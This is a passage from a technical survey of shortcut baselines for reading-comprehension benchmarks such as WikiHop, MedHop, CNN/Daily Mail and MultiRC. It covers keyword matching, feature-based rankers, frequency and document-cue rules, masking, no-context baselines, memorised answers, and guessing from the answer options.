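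The shortfall may be smaller than the table suggests. Nearly all MedHop training questions have nine candidates, so random guessing should get about 11% of them right. If the test questions are similar, the random system's 13.9% was partly luck, and TF-IDF's 9.0% is about two points below chance, with a standard error of 1.2 points. The validated MedHop scores are even less certain. They are all multiples of 1/49, which suggests that the set has only 49 questions and that TF-IDF got seven right while the random system got ten. We can be confident that the baseline doesn't beat chance on MedHop, but less confident that it does worse than chance.

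### How many documents people thought were needed

Welbl and colleagues also inspected 100 WikiHop development questions themselves. For 45%, the answer followed from several documents or was at least likely given them. Another 26% had more than one plausible answer. West Suffolk, for instance, is in both Suffolk and England, and both were candidates. For 20%, the documents didn't support the answer or Wikipedia disagreed with Wikidata. Just 9% needed only one document. One of these asked for the father of Louis Auguste, and a document that mentioned him also mentioned the French king Louis XIV.

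The crowd workers gave a very different figure. For each development question, three workers read the question and its answer written as a fact, along with the chain of documents leading to it, and judged whether the fact followed and whether it needed one document or several. Where a majority agreed on whether the fact followed, they judged that 59.8% of the facts followed, 14.2% were likely and 25.9% did not follow. Of the facts they considered at least likely, they said 44.1% needed only one document.

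Some of the difference comes from background knowledge. One question asks for the citizenship of Witold Cichy, whose article calls him a Polish footballer. A second article says that his birthplace is in Poland. The program that built WikiHop treated these articles as a chain because the first one doesn't contain the word "Poland", but any reader who knows what "Polish" means can answer from the first article alone.

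The workers also had an easier task than a system does. They knew the answer and saw none of the documents leading to wrong candidates, so a hint in one document could seem sufficient. They did not agree closely on the number of documents, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.281, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If individual votes split about as evenly as the majority verdicts, two workers agreed roughly 65% of the time, compared with 51% by chance.

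The figures also have different denominators, since 9% is a share of all the questions inspected and 44.1% is a share of the supported facts. This alone explains little of the gap, because 9 of the researchers' 80 supported questions is still only 11%. But the researchers put each question in their sample into only one category, so some of the 26 with several plausible answers may also have needed only one document.

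The two checks gave closer results for the share of WikiHop questions that work as intended, with a supported answer that requires more than one document. This share was about 41% by the crowd's judgment (55.9% of the 74% that were supported) and 45% by the researchers'. On either estimate, fewer than half of the questions clearly work as intended.

### What a weak keyword match leaves open

Welbl and colleagues conclude that lexical matching with a single document "is not enough to build a strong predictive model" for either dataset. Their results support this for the matcher they used, but don't show that a better reading model would also need more than one document.

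Chen and Durrett found that a neural model that examined each sentence separately could locate the answer to more than half of WikiHop's questions. Locating the right sentence is easier than choosing the right answer, so their figure isn't directly comparable with 25.6%. But it suggests that much of what TF-IDF missed was in single documents, worded differently from the question.

*Multi-hop Reading Comprehension across Multiple Documents by Reasoning over Heterogeneous Graphs* provides related evidence.

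In this 2019 paper, researchers tested a trained model with and without the graph it uses to pass information between documents. They sorted the development questions by whether crowd workers had labeled them as needing one document or several. The graph raised accuracy from 67.0% to 71.0% on the 2,601 questions labeled as needing several documents, and from 66.7% to 67.8% on the 2,069 labeled as needing one. The labels therefore seem to be informative, although the model answered two thirds of the several-document questions correctly without the graph.

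A low TF-IDF score also doesn't rule out other shortcuts. A baseline that always chooses the candidate most often correct for the same relation in training scores 38.8% on WikiHop, well above TF-IDF. On MedHop, where keyword matching fails, the same baseline scores 58.4%, higher than every other system Welbl and colleagues tested on the ordinary version of the dataset.

A score of 25.6% was also not especially weak for the time. FastQA, one of the two neural readers in the original tests, scored 25.7% on all the WikiHop test questions and 27.2% on the validated ones, where TF-IDF scored 36.7%. The comparison is a little unfair to FastQA, which had to mark the answer in the text without using the list of candidates. BiDAF, the other neural reader, had the same restriction and scored 42.9% on all the questions and 49.7% on the validated ones.

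Keyword search remained useful as part of larger systems. *Explore, Propose, and Assemble* (2019) describes a multi-hop reader that uses TF-IDF to choose its first document on WikiHop. The reader omits that step on MedHop because TF-IDF had done so poorly there.

### Later scores and present use

Accuracy on WikiHop rose quickly after BiDAF's 42.9%. By 2019, the graph-based model had reached 70.9% on the test set, and a vote among 15 versions of it reached 74.3%. *Longformer* (2020), a language model designed for long inputs, scored 81.9% in May 2020. *RealFormer* (2020) reports 84.4%, which put it first on the leaderboard in June 2021.

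The human accuracy usually used for comparison is 74%, but it comes from one annotator who answered 100 questions, so its standard error is over four points. It also reflects faults in the dataset, since nobody can reliably infer an answer that the documents don't support. On 100 validated questions, human accuracy was 85%.

Those faults make the highest scores hard to interpret. The researchers judged that 20% of their sample lacked proper support, and the crowd workers put the share at about 26%. If the test set is similar, a system that scores 84.4% must be getting some unsupported questions right through stored knowledge, patterns in the data or luck. Some of these questions may have support in documents outside the chain that the workers saw, which would reduce the number of unsupported questions, but probably not to zero.

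Longformer's development results also suggest that reading across long stretches of text helps less on WikiHop than one might expect. The model scored 73.8% with an input length of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 71.7% with 512. The documents for an average question total nearly 1,400 words, so the shorter input can hold only about a third of that text at once.

Researchers still use WikiHop, mostly as a source of questions for other experiments. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (Candussio, 2026) used the first 1,000 WikiHop questions to test whether language models answer better after checking their own first attempts. In preliminary tests, the models had trouble reading entries such as "occupation cao chong" as questions, so Candussio had a small language model rewrite them as full sentences. This rewriting could also affect a lexical baseline by changing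 which words match. Candussio did not use MedHop because it covers few topics and its answers are codes such as DB00072.

Hugging Face's public copy of the two datasets, *qangaroo*, includes the answers to the training and development questions, so current language models may have been trained on them. Newer multi-hop tests often start from other material. Tao and colleagues, for example, built part of their 2026 benchmark from MuSiQue, a later set of multi-hop questions. MedHopQA, a newer biomedical benchmark, is unrelated to MedHop despite its name. *UETQuintet at BioCreative IX* (2026) says MedHopQA's questions cover the symptoms, genetics and treatment of diseases. To protect the test, MedHopQA's organizers released roughly 10,000 questions without identifying the 1,000 that would be scored.

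## Ranking candidates by hand-designed features

The sliding window and the TF-IDF search both use a scoring rule that a designer fixed in advance. A feature-based ranker learns its rule from training questions. The designer chooses the features, which are measurements of each candidate answer, such as how often it occurs in the text, and training determines how much each feature counts. On MedHop, where the candidate with the best keyword match tends to be wrong, a trained ranker could learn to count a good match against a candidate.

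### Turning candidates into numbers

In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) used a ranker to examine a benchmark that DeepMind researchers had made from CNN and Daily Mail articles, which come with bullet-point summaries. Each question is a bullet point with one name blanked out, and the system must pick the missing name from those in the article, about 26 on average. The DeepMind team masked the names, replacing them with numbered markers, so that a system couldn't answer using outside information about people in the news.

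In one question, an expert who monitors entity 0 says it is clearly "leaning toward" an entity left blank. The article quotes entity 116, who follows entity 0 closely, as saying it "is leaning toward" entity 60. The right answer is entity 60, and entity 116 is one of the wrong candidates.

The ranker turns each candidate into a list of numbers. The table uses three features. The first two come from the article's sentence, while the mention counts and the weights are invented.

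| Feature | Weight | Entity 60 | Entity 116 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same two words before it as before the blank (1 = yes) | 3.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average distance to the question's words | −0.1 | 3.0 | 11.5 |
| Mentions in the article | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| **Score** | | **3.70** | **0.85** |

Each score is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. Entity 116 has more mentions, but the matching words "leaning toward" outweigh them. Without the first feature, the scores would be 0.70 and 0.85, and the ranker would choose the wrong name.

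### Learning from pairs

Chen and colleagues trained their ranker with LambdaMART, a method that compares candidates in pairs. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, explains it for search engines, which rank web pages. If the right answer has the score r and a wrong candidate has the score w, the method converts the difference into a probability that the right answer belongs above the wrong one:

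P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − w))

When the two scores are equal, P is 0.5. When the right answer scores 3.70 and the wrong candidate scores 0.85, P is 0.945. Training raises the right answer's score and lowers the wrong candidate's in proportion to 1 − P, which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.055 in the second. The changes are largest when the wrong candidate scores higher than the right answer.

LambdaMART also multiplies each push by how much swapping the two candidates would change the final result. Chen and colleagues counted only whether the right answer came first, so only swaps involving first place mattered.

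The example uses fixed weights for simplicity, but LambdaMART builds a series of small decision trees. Each tree sorts candidates into groups with yes-or-no tests, such as whether the average distance is below five words, and gives every candidate in a group the same adjustment. LambdaMART fits each new tree to the pushes that remain after the earlier trees, and a candidate's score is the sum of its adjustments. Trees can express rules that fixed weights can't, such as counting mentions only if the candidate doesn't appear in the question.

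### How the ranker did on CNN/Daily Mail

The table gives the percentage of test questions each system answered correctly. The word-distance rule and the 2015 neural readers come from the DeepMind team's original paper.

| System | CNN | Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Word-distance rule | 50.9 | 55.5 |
| Best 2015 neural reader | 63.8 | 69.0 |
| Feature-based ranker | 67.9 | 68.3 |
| Chen and colleagues' neural network | 72.7 | 76.0 |

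The ranker beat every neural reader in the original 2015 paper on CNN and came within a point of the best one on Daily Mail. Those readers' scores are therefore little evidence that they understood the articles in a way the ranker didn't. The newer network was clearly better than the ranker on both datasets.

To find out what the network's advantage consisted of, Chen and colleagues sorted 100 CNN development questions by hand and checked both systems' answers.

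| What the question requires | Questions | Ranker correct | Network correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the words around the blank | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Recognizing a paraphrase in one sentence | 41 | 32 | 39 |
| Using a partial clue | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Combining several sentences | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Unanswerable because of wrong name markers | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or very hard | 17 | 2 | 1 |

Only two questions needed information from several sentences, and each system got one right. The network's whole lead came from paraphrases and partial clues. It was better at recognizing the same fact in different words, which doesn't require combining facts.

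With a sample of 100, the true share of multi-sentence questions could be as high as about 7%. It may also be higher because Chen and colleagues put any question that fitted several categories into the first one on their list, and "partial clue" came before "several sentences". When the DeepMind team prepared the articles, they used software meant to give every mention of the same person the same marker, which made some of the links between sentences that a reader would otherwise have to make.

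### Removing one feature at a time

A ranker's score alone doesn't show which regularities it used. Researchers can find out through ablation, which means removing a feature, retraining the ranker and measuring the drop in its score. Chen and colleagues did this for each of their eight feature types, starting from a complete ranker that got 67.1% of the CNN development questions right.

| Feature type | Text it uses | Accuracy without it |
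|---|---|---|
| Whether the candidate is in the article | Whole article | 67.1 |
| Whether it is in the question | Question only | 67.0 |
| How often it occurs in the article | Whole article | 63.7 |
| Where it first occurs | Whole article | 65.9 |
| N-gram match: the same one or two words beside the candidate and the blank | Neighboring words | 60.5 |
| Average distance to the question's words | Whole article | 65.4 |
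| Whether it shares a sentence with a name or verb from the question | One sentence | 66.0 |
| Whether it has the same grammatical link to a word as the blank does | One sentence | 65.6 |

Removing the n-gram match lowers the score by 6.6 points. Finding a nearly identical phrase evidently helps on this benchmark, as in the example about entity 60. The next largest drop, about half as big at 3.4 points, comes from removing frequency, probably because bullet points tend to be about the people an article mentions most. Removing the first feature has no effect because every candidate is in the article.

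Frequency, first position and word distance are features computed from the whole article, but they don't link one fact to another, even when a ranker combines them from several documents.

To test for cross-document reasoning, a researcher could train one ranker on features from single documents and another that also has features pooled across documents. If the first does just as well, pooling doesn't improve performance on the benchmark. The researcher would have to leave out any feature that hand-codes a chain between documents, such as whether some name appears with the candidate in one document and with the question's subject in another, because a ranker with that feature can do part of the reasoning it is supposed to lack.

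Removing one feature at a time can also understate the importance of overlapping features. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced *SQuAD*, a benchmark of over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a stretch of the paragraph. Their baseline was logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the totals into probabilities. They scored it with F1, which gives partial credit for an answer that shares some words with the right one.

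The regression scored 51.0 on the development questions. Without features that pair particular question words with words in or near the answer, it scored 45.4, a drop of 5.6 points. Without features that trace grammatical paths between words, it scored 46.4, a drop of 4.6. Without both, it scored 35.8, a drop of 15.2. This is more than the two separate drops combined because each group of features partly makes up for the loss of the other.

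A feature's score on its own can also understate how much it contributes to the full ranker. Tian and Li (2016), in *Machine Comprehension Based on Learning to Rank*, built another ranker for CNN/Daily Mail. One group of its features compared the kinds of event that the question and a sentence describe. Alone, these features got only 22.0% of CNN questions right, compared with 35.0% for frequency, but removing them from the full ranker lowered its score from 65.8% to 62.5%.

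Researchers now use similar methods on other kinds of benchmarks. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, trained a random forest, a large group of decision trees, on hand-designed features of questions about videos, without giving it the videos. They trained it on four fifths of the test questions at a time and scored it on the rest. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding, it reached 43.0%, compared with 34.0% for a baseline that relied on the most frequent answers. For questions about an object's size, nearly all of the forest's predictive power came from the average size of that type of object; dishwashers, for example, hardly vary in size.

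Brown and colleagues warn that many of these features use the correct answers to other test questions, which a model under evaluation would not have. The forest's score therefore measures what a system could exploit in the benchmark, not what existing models exploit. In law, *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) describes an audit of 5,000 three-word phrases used to predict the outcomes of UK employment tribunal cases. The audit flagged 200 phrases as likely to reveal the outcome, so that researchers could test the effect of removing them.

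### Why a trained ranker is a stricter test

An untrained matcher can do badly on a benchmark simply because its fixed rule doesn't suit the questions. A trained ranker is less likely to fail this way because it is trained to use any helpful patterns that its features can express. On SQuAD's test questions, the sliding window with the distance score got an F1 of 20.0, while the regression got 51.0 and people got 86.8. Someone who tried only the sliding window would have greatly overestimated how much of SQuAD is beyond simple methods.

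The regression uses only features of the candidate, the question and the sentence that contains the candidate. It still chose a candidate from the right sentence 79.3% of the time, and it mostly struggled to select the exact words. This fits Rajpurkar and colleagues' finding that only 13.6% of the 192 questions they inspected needed several sentences to answer.

A ranker doesn't necessarily need much training data. Tian and Li's ranker scored 63.9% on CNN after training on about 100 examples, roughly the same as the best 2015 neural reader, which trained on about 380,000. The method is therefore practical for benchmarks with only a few hundred questions, at least if their patterns are as simple as CNN's.

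### When the ranker fails

A ranker can also do badly because its designer chose the wrong features or training method. Tian and Li tried nine training methods on the same CNN features and got results from 18.0% to 65.8%. The worst method did only about half as well as the frequency feature alone, even though frequency was among the features tested. If they had tried only that method, they might have concluded that surface features were far from enough to answer CNN questions.

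A low score is particularly easy to misread when a benchmark supplies several documents per question. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains about 95,000 questions from trivia websites, with an average of six documents for each. The Wikipedia part of the benchmark combines all of a question's articles, 1.8 on average, while the web part gives a system one page at a time.

Joshi and colleagues trained a LambdaMART ranker on features of each candidate's context and Wikipedia entry. They compared it with BiDAF, a neural reader that Welbl and colleagues had also tried on WikiHop. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered exactly right.

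| | Wikipedia | Web |
|---|---|---|
| Ranker | 22.5 | 24.0 |
| BiDAF | 40.3 | 40.7 |
| Person | 79.7 | 75.4 |
| Questions with the right answer among the ranker's candidates | 71.7 | 66.4 |

The ranker chose from a list of Wikipedia titles of up to five words that occurred in sentences sharing at least one word with the question. For about 30% of the questions, the list didn't include the right answer. When it did, the ranker chose that answer only about a third of the time.

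These scores don't show that TriviaQA requires cross-document reasoning. For part of the benchmark, an annotator confirmed that the document contained all the facts needed to answer the question. The web test set has 733 such questions with 769 documents, so nearly all have just one document. Even on these questions, the ranker got only 30.2% right and BiDAF got 49.5%.

Differences in wording explain some of the difficulty. In a sample of questions from the Wikipedia part, 69% had a different grammatical structure from the sentence with the answer, 41% used synonyms for important words, and 40% needed several sentences to answer, with some overlap between these groups. The documents are also long, averaging nearly 2,900 words, so the ranker has many wrong candidates to choose from.

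### A benchmark meant to need several sentences

*Looking Beyond the Surface* (Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2018) introduced MultiRC, a set of nearly 6,000 questions about single paragraphs. Its creators did more than MCTest's to ensure that each question needed several sentences. The question writers listed the sentences needed for the answer. Other workers then saw the question with just one of those sentences and judged whether they could answer it. The researchers dropped a question if most workers could answer it from any one sentence.

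They also ran a similar check on about 60 MCTest questions labeled as needing several sentences, using every sentence in the story, and found that about half needed only one. This result is much less favorable to MCTest's labels than that of Sugawara and colleagues. The sample was small, and workers may have counted a good guess as an answer, but the result is a reason to trust the labels less.

A MultiRC question can have several right answers, so a system must accept or reject each option separately. Khashabi and colleagues' surface baseline is a logistic regression that uses the lengths of the paragraph, question and option, and the words that occur in them. They scored it with F1a, which balances precision (the share of accepted options that are right) against recall (the share of right options accepted). The regression scored 63.5 on the test questions, compared with 47.6 for random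 choice and 81.8 for people.

Random choice is a poor baseline for judging the regression, because accepting every option scores much higher. The random baseline accepts each option with a probability of one half, and its score of 47.6 implies that about 45% of the test options are right. Accepting every option would give a precision of 45% and a recall of 100%, for an F1a of about 62.5, only one point below the regression. On the development questions, the same calculation gives 56.1, against 63.7 for the regression. Surface features therefore seem to help somewhat, but much less than the comparison with random choice suggests.

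Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, provide stronger evidence that surface features work on MultiRC. For each option, their program finds the sentence with the highest value of

0.4 × (words shared with the question) + 1.0 × (words shared with the option)

It then passes only the two word counts for that sentence to a logistic regression, which accepts or rejects the option. Their version of F1a averages the scores for right and wrong options, so their scores aren't comparable with those of Khashabi and colleagues. Under this version, always giving the same verdict earns at most 36.3. The program scored 58.1, while BERT, reading the whole paragraph, scored 67.3. The program therefore achieved about 70% of BERT's improvement over a constant verdict.

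This result is compatible with the workers' judgment that no single sentence was enough. The workers had to answer the question before anyone had written the options, whereas the program only judges options it is given. In one MultiRC question, a reader must connect five sentences to work out that the man stalking Mary is Timothy, whom she hit with a golf club. But a system can reject an option without connecting those sentences if no sentence in the paragraph gives that option much support.

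## Guessing from answer frequency, document presence or the question alone

The baselines so far all compare words in the question or the candidates with words in the text. Other systems are even simpler and do not relate the question to the content of the text. They count names, look up which answers were common in the training questions, or use the question and candidates without any documents. None of them can combine facts from different documents, but on some benchmarks they score close to systems that read all the documents.

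### Three counting rules

Welbl and colleagues tried three counting rules on WikiHop and MedHop. The first picks the candidate that the documents mention most often and breaks ties at random. The second picks the candidate that was most often the right answer to training questions of the same type. On WikiHop, the type is the relation, such as "country" or "occupation". MedHop has only one relation, so the rule uses a single ranking of drugs for every question.

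The third is the document-cue rule, which ignores the question. For a document d and a candidate c, cooccurrence(d, c) is the number of training questions that had d among their documents and c as the right answer. A candidate's score is its highest count with any of the documents supplied:

score(c) = max over all documents d of cooccurrence(d, c)

The rule only needs to know which documents are present, so it works without reading a word of them.

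Before filtering, the London article accompanied 21,920 WikiHop training questions whose answer was the United Kingdom, and the Shanghai article accompanied 3,628 whose answer was the People's Republic of China. If a question about a park in Shanghai came with both articles, and these were the highest counts for the two candidates, the rule would answer "United Kingdom". The rule uses raw counts instead of percentages, which favors common answers. The highest count was 68,233, or 12.9% of the training questions, for the article on U.S. states and the answer "United States of America".

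### Filtering WikiHop

The table gives the percentage of questions each baseline answered correctly before and after Welbl and colleagues filtered the dataset.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document-cue rule | 74.6 | 36.7 |
| Most frequent answer for the question type | 41.2 | 38.8 |
| TF-IDF | 43.8 | 25.6 |
| Number of training questions | 527,773 | 43,738 |

On the unfiltered dataset, the document-cue rule answered nearly three quarters of the questions correctly without using the text of the question or the documents. A neural reader with the same score could have learned only that rule.

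To weaken these patterns, Welbl and colleagues first limited each answer to 0.1% of the dataset and left out articles about the United States. They then discarded every question in which a document and a candidate answer had a co-occurrence count above 20. One answer accounted for at least 12.9% of the questions in the "before" figures, so those figures seem to predate both steps, and the table doesn't isolate the effect of the second. Welbl and colleagues attribute the loss of about 92% of their training questions to the second step.

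Even after filtering, the document-cue rule was right about three times as often as random choice (11.5%). One likely reason is that the cutoff limits how often a document-answer pair occurs, but not how reliably the document predicts the answer. A document that appears with 15 training questions, all with the same answer, passes the filter and is still an excellent clue.

The most-frequent-answer rule's score hardly fell. The rule chooses only among the candidates for one question, typically about 14, and some of those were still right more often than others, even though no answer could dominate the dataset any more. TF-IDF doesn't use either kind of count, so its 18-point drop means the filter also removed many questions that a keyword search could answer.

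Choosing the most frequently mentioned candidate scored only 10.6% on the filtered WikiHop dataset. This method worked much better on the CNN questions, but WikiHop was designed to include documents about the wrong candidates too.

### Masking the answers

MedHop has the same problem, but with 1,620 training questions it was too small to filter in this way. Some drugs have many more known interactions than others (743 for aspirin, 34 for isotretinoin), so a system can do well by preferring drugs like aspirin.

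Welbl and colleagues therefore masked the candidates by replacing each one with one of 100 placeholders, both in the list of candidates and in the documents. A sentence might then read "Mumbai is the most populous city in MASK7". A candidate keeps the same placeholder throughout one question but usually gets a different one in the next, so counts from the training questions no longer help identify the answer. The table gives accuracy on all the test questions.

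| | WikiHop | WikiHop, masked | MedHop | MedHop, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.5 | 12.2 | 13.9 | 14.1 |
| Most mentioned | 10.6 | 13.9 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| Most frequent answer | 38.8 | 12.0 | 58.4 | 10.4 |
| Document-cue rule | 36.7 | 7.4 | 44.9 | 15.2 |
| TF-IDF | 25.6 | 14.4 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| FastQA | 25.7 | 35.8 | 23.1 | 31.3 |
| BiDAF | 42.9 | 54.5 | 47.8 | 33.7 |

Both rules that rely on training counts fell to around chance or below. The document-cue rule's 7.4% on WikiHop is too far below chance to be random variation, and the paper doesn't explain it. TF-IDF also lost most of its advantage on WikiHop, probably because placeholders, unlike long names, can't share words with the question or with part of a document.

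Masking raised the two neural readers' scores on WikiHop because they have to mark the exact answer in the text, and a single placeholder is easier to mark than a name of several words, so the gain doesn't reflect better reasoning. MedHop's drug names were already single codes, so masking didn't make them easier to mark, and BiDAF lost 14 points there. This suggests that much of BiDAF's original score came from recognizing particular drugs. FastQA also improved on MedHop, which this explanation doesn't account for.

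On MedHop, masking also changes how BiDAF compares with a rule that ignores the documents. Without masking, BiDAF scored ten points lower than the rule. Masking reduced BiDAF's score but left it more than three times the rule's.

Even with masking, a current language model that already knows where Mumbai is could work out from the example sentence that MASK7 is India, and would then need only one of the three documents. Masking can also hide useful information that isn't a shortcut, such as whether a candidate is a city or a country.

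### A trained model without the documents

The most-frequent-answer rule uses only the question's relation. Chen and Durrett's no-context network uses the full question. It turns the question into a list of numbers h(q) and each candidate into a list h(c), and scores the pair with a table of trained weights W:

score(c) = h(q)ᵀ W h(c)

Training adjusts the network's weights so that right answers score higher than wrong ones. The network can therefore learn which kinds of answer go with which kinds of question, and apply this to names that were never right answers in training.

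It scored 59.7% on the WikiHop development questions, compared with 56.0% for Coref-GRU, a published system that did read the documents. Its score was also about 21 points above what the most-frequent-answer rule scored on the test questions.

Answer types probably account for part of the difference. One WikiHop question asks for the employer of someone called Navarro, and the National Autonomous University of Mexico is the only candidate that could be an employer. WikiHop's rule for choosing candidates of the right type was evidently too loose to prevent this.

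Chen and Durrett then turned HotpotQA, which systems normally answer by marking words in the text, into a multiple-choice test. Each question came with the right answer and nine names chosen at random from the documents, so chance was 10%. The no-context network scored 68.0%. Choosing the wrong answers at random makes it especially useful to know what type of answer a question needs, since a question asking for a city may have only one city among its ten candidates. Better-chosen wrong answers would presumably have lowered the score.

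They also trained two readers that were given the documents. These scored 70.0% and 68.8% on the same questions, at most two points more than the network without documents. Adding more random distractors lowered all three scores but left them close together.

Another version of the better reader scored 76.0%, which shows that the documents did contain useful information. Chen and Durrett trained that version to mark answers in the text and gave it the candidates only at test time. Matching questions to candidates couldn't help it during training, so the training favored learning from the documents more. But on WikiHop, the same change gave 59.9%, no better than the no-context network. Chen and Durrett recommend marking answers in the text where possible, and checking a no-context baseline wherever a benchmark uses multiple choice.

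### Leaving out the passage or the question

Chen and Durrett took the idea for their no-context baseline from an earlier paper. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran this kind of check on five benchmarks and also tested systems given the passage but no question. They kept each neural reader's design but corrupted its data. They removed the question by giving each passage a randomly chosen one while keeping the passage's original answer. They removed the passage by substituting a random one or scattering the possible answers through gibberish.

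In *STARC*, Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020) ran similar tests with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on the RACE exam questions and on their own benchmark, OneStopQA. The table combines the main results. The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, and the rest are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Everything | No passage | No question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
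| Children's Book Test, missing nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| RACE | 82.9 | 47.1 | 60.8 |
| OneStopQA | 86.0 | 37.2 | 68.8 |

In the Children's Book Test, a system reads 20 sentences from a story and fills in a word missing from the 21st. Systems could fill in at least half of the missing names and nouns without the 20 sentences. SQuAD, where the system must mark the answer in the passage, was the least open to guessing.

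CNN and Who-did-What are both news benchmarks that ask for a missing name, but only CNN masks the names. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that readers of Who-did-What memorize facts about particular people, and they take the contrast as support for masking. The number of candidates complicates this argument, because Who-did-What offers 3.5 names per question on average, which puts chance near 30%. CNN offers about 26, which puts chance around 4%, so its 25.6% isn't low compared with chance.

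A system that scores well without the passage may still be weak when given all its inputs. On bAbI, a set of 20 artificial tasks with computer-generated stories, Kaushik and Lipton's reader got 93% on one task with all its inputs and 91% without the story. On another task, it got 60% without the question but only 39% with it, so the full system had evidently failed to learn the task.

Berzak and colleagues designed OneStopQA to resist guessing. Of the three wrong options, one misreads the sentences that contain the answer, one refers to another part of the passage, and one sounds plausible but has no support in the passage. RoBERTa's accuracy without the passage was ten points lower on OneStopQA than on RACE, but its accuracy without the question was eight points higher. The passage always supports the right option, so a model can often find it without the question by checking each option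 against the text, much as the word-counting program did on MultiRC.

When Berzak and colleagues removed both the passage and the question, RoBERTa scored 40.0% on RACE and 34.7% on OneStopQA, compared with 25% by chance on both. Most of its ability to guess therefore came from the answer options.

Given the question but no passage, people answered about 39% of RACE questions and 32% of OneStopQA questions correctly, compared with about 47% and 37% for RoBERTa. People and RoBERTa were both right on 18% of RACE questions and 12% of OneStopQA questions, almost exactly what one would expect if their successes were unrelated (0.471 × 0.393 is 18.5%, and 0.372 × 0.319 is 11.9%). Asking people to guess is therefore a poor way to find out what a trained model can exploit.

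### Language models that already know the answer

The small networks in these early tests learned mostly from the benchmark's own training questions. Current language models also store facts from their general training, so they can sometimes answer a multi-hop question without any documents or answer options.

*GRASP* (2026), which presents a search system for multi-hop questions, includes such a test of Gemini 3 Flash. The three benchmarks, MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2Wiki, all consist of multi-hop questions and draw on Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 questions that the model answered exactly right.

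| Gemini 3 Flash with | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 17.8 | 39.6 | 39.5 |
| The results of one search | 26.6 | 36.1 | 57.2 |
| The full GRASP system | 50.5 | 73.7 | 63.1 |

On HotpotQA, the model without documents achieved more than 60% of the full system's score. *GRASP* attributes this largely to recalled facts, since HotpotQA has circulated widely and covers general Wikipedia knowledge, and contrasts HotpotQA with the more carefully built MuSiQue. But the model did just as well without documents on 2Wiki, so the result isn't unique to HotpotQA. A single search lowered the score on 2Wiki, which suggests that poor search results can cause a model to miss questions it would otherwise answer correctly.

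A model that answers correctly without the documents may still have followed the chain of reasoning. It may have learned in training that the gardens are in Mumbai and that Mumbai is in India, and combined the two facts. Its correct answer shows only that it didn't need to find either fact in the documents.

Models can answer some questions from memory even when the questions were designed to require long web searches. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that MiniMax M2.5, without any tools, correctly answered 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, a benchmark of this kind, in at least one of four attempts. The figure for a single attempt would be lower. The paper introduces 335 new questions that each depend on a fact published in the preceding 90 days. Every model tested scored below 2% on these without tools, although people needed about as much effort to research them as the BrowseComp questions.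 The new questions also avoid famous events, so the drop reflects the facts' obscurity as well as their recency.

*RECON* (2026), a test of memory over long case files, used a stricter definition, counting an answer as known only if at least two of three language models got it right without the files. The models tried all 1,604 questions and were told to abstain if unsure. By this definition, 190 answers (11.8%) were known. Requiring agreement and allowing abstention reduce lucky guesses, but also miss facts that only one model knows.

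### Clues in the options

Researchers withhold the question too when they want to measure the clues in the options separately. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. The benchmarks they used test general knowledge and have no documents, but the method works for any multiple-choice test.

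| Benchmark | Chance | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50 | 83 |
| MMLU | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options instead of four, and a language model wrote the extra wrong ones. The added options lowered the chance score but made the right answers easier to pick out, so adding options doesn't necessarily reduce guessing.

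When Chandak and colleagues prompted the same model instead of training it, it got 23% on MMLU-Pro. The 41% measures how well a model can guess from the options alone after training on the benchmark, and the 23% is closer to what an ordinary model would get without that training. Neither figure shows that a model uses clues in the options when it can also see the question.

Larger models can use the options in more elaborate ways. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models only the options from three benchmarks. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers then read 180 written reasoning traces from three of the other models. In some traces, the model relied on superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In others, it recalled facts, ruled out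 false statements or tried to guess the missing question. On ARC, when a model guessed a question and chose the right option, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly. The traces may not fully reflect how the models reached their answers.

One question was about demonstrating an exothermic (heat-releasing) reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine, but because it was the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. After the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

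Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) turned this distinction into a rule in *BenchMarker*. Their program flags a shortcut only if language models choose the right option without seeing the question and also fail to guess what the question was. This rule suits a test of knowledge, where inferring the question and answering it takes much of the intended skill. It is too lenient for a test of cross-document reasoning, because a model that infers the question and answers it from memory still hasn't used the documents.

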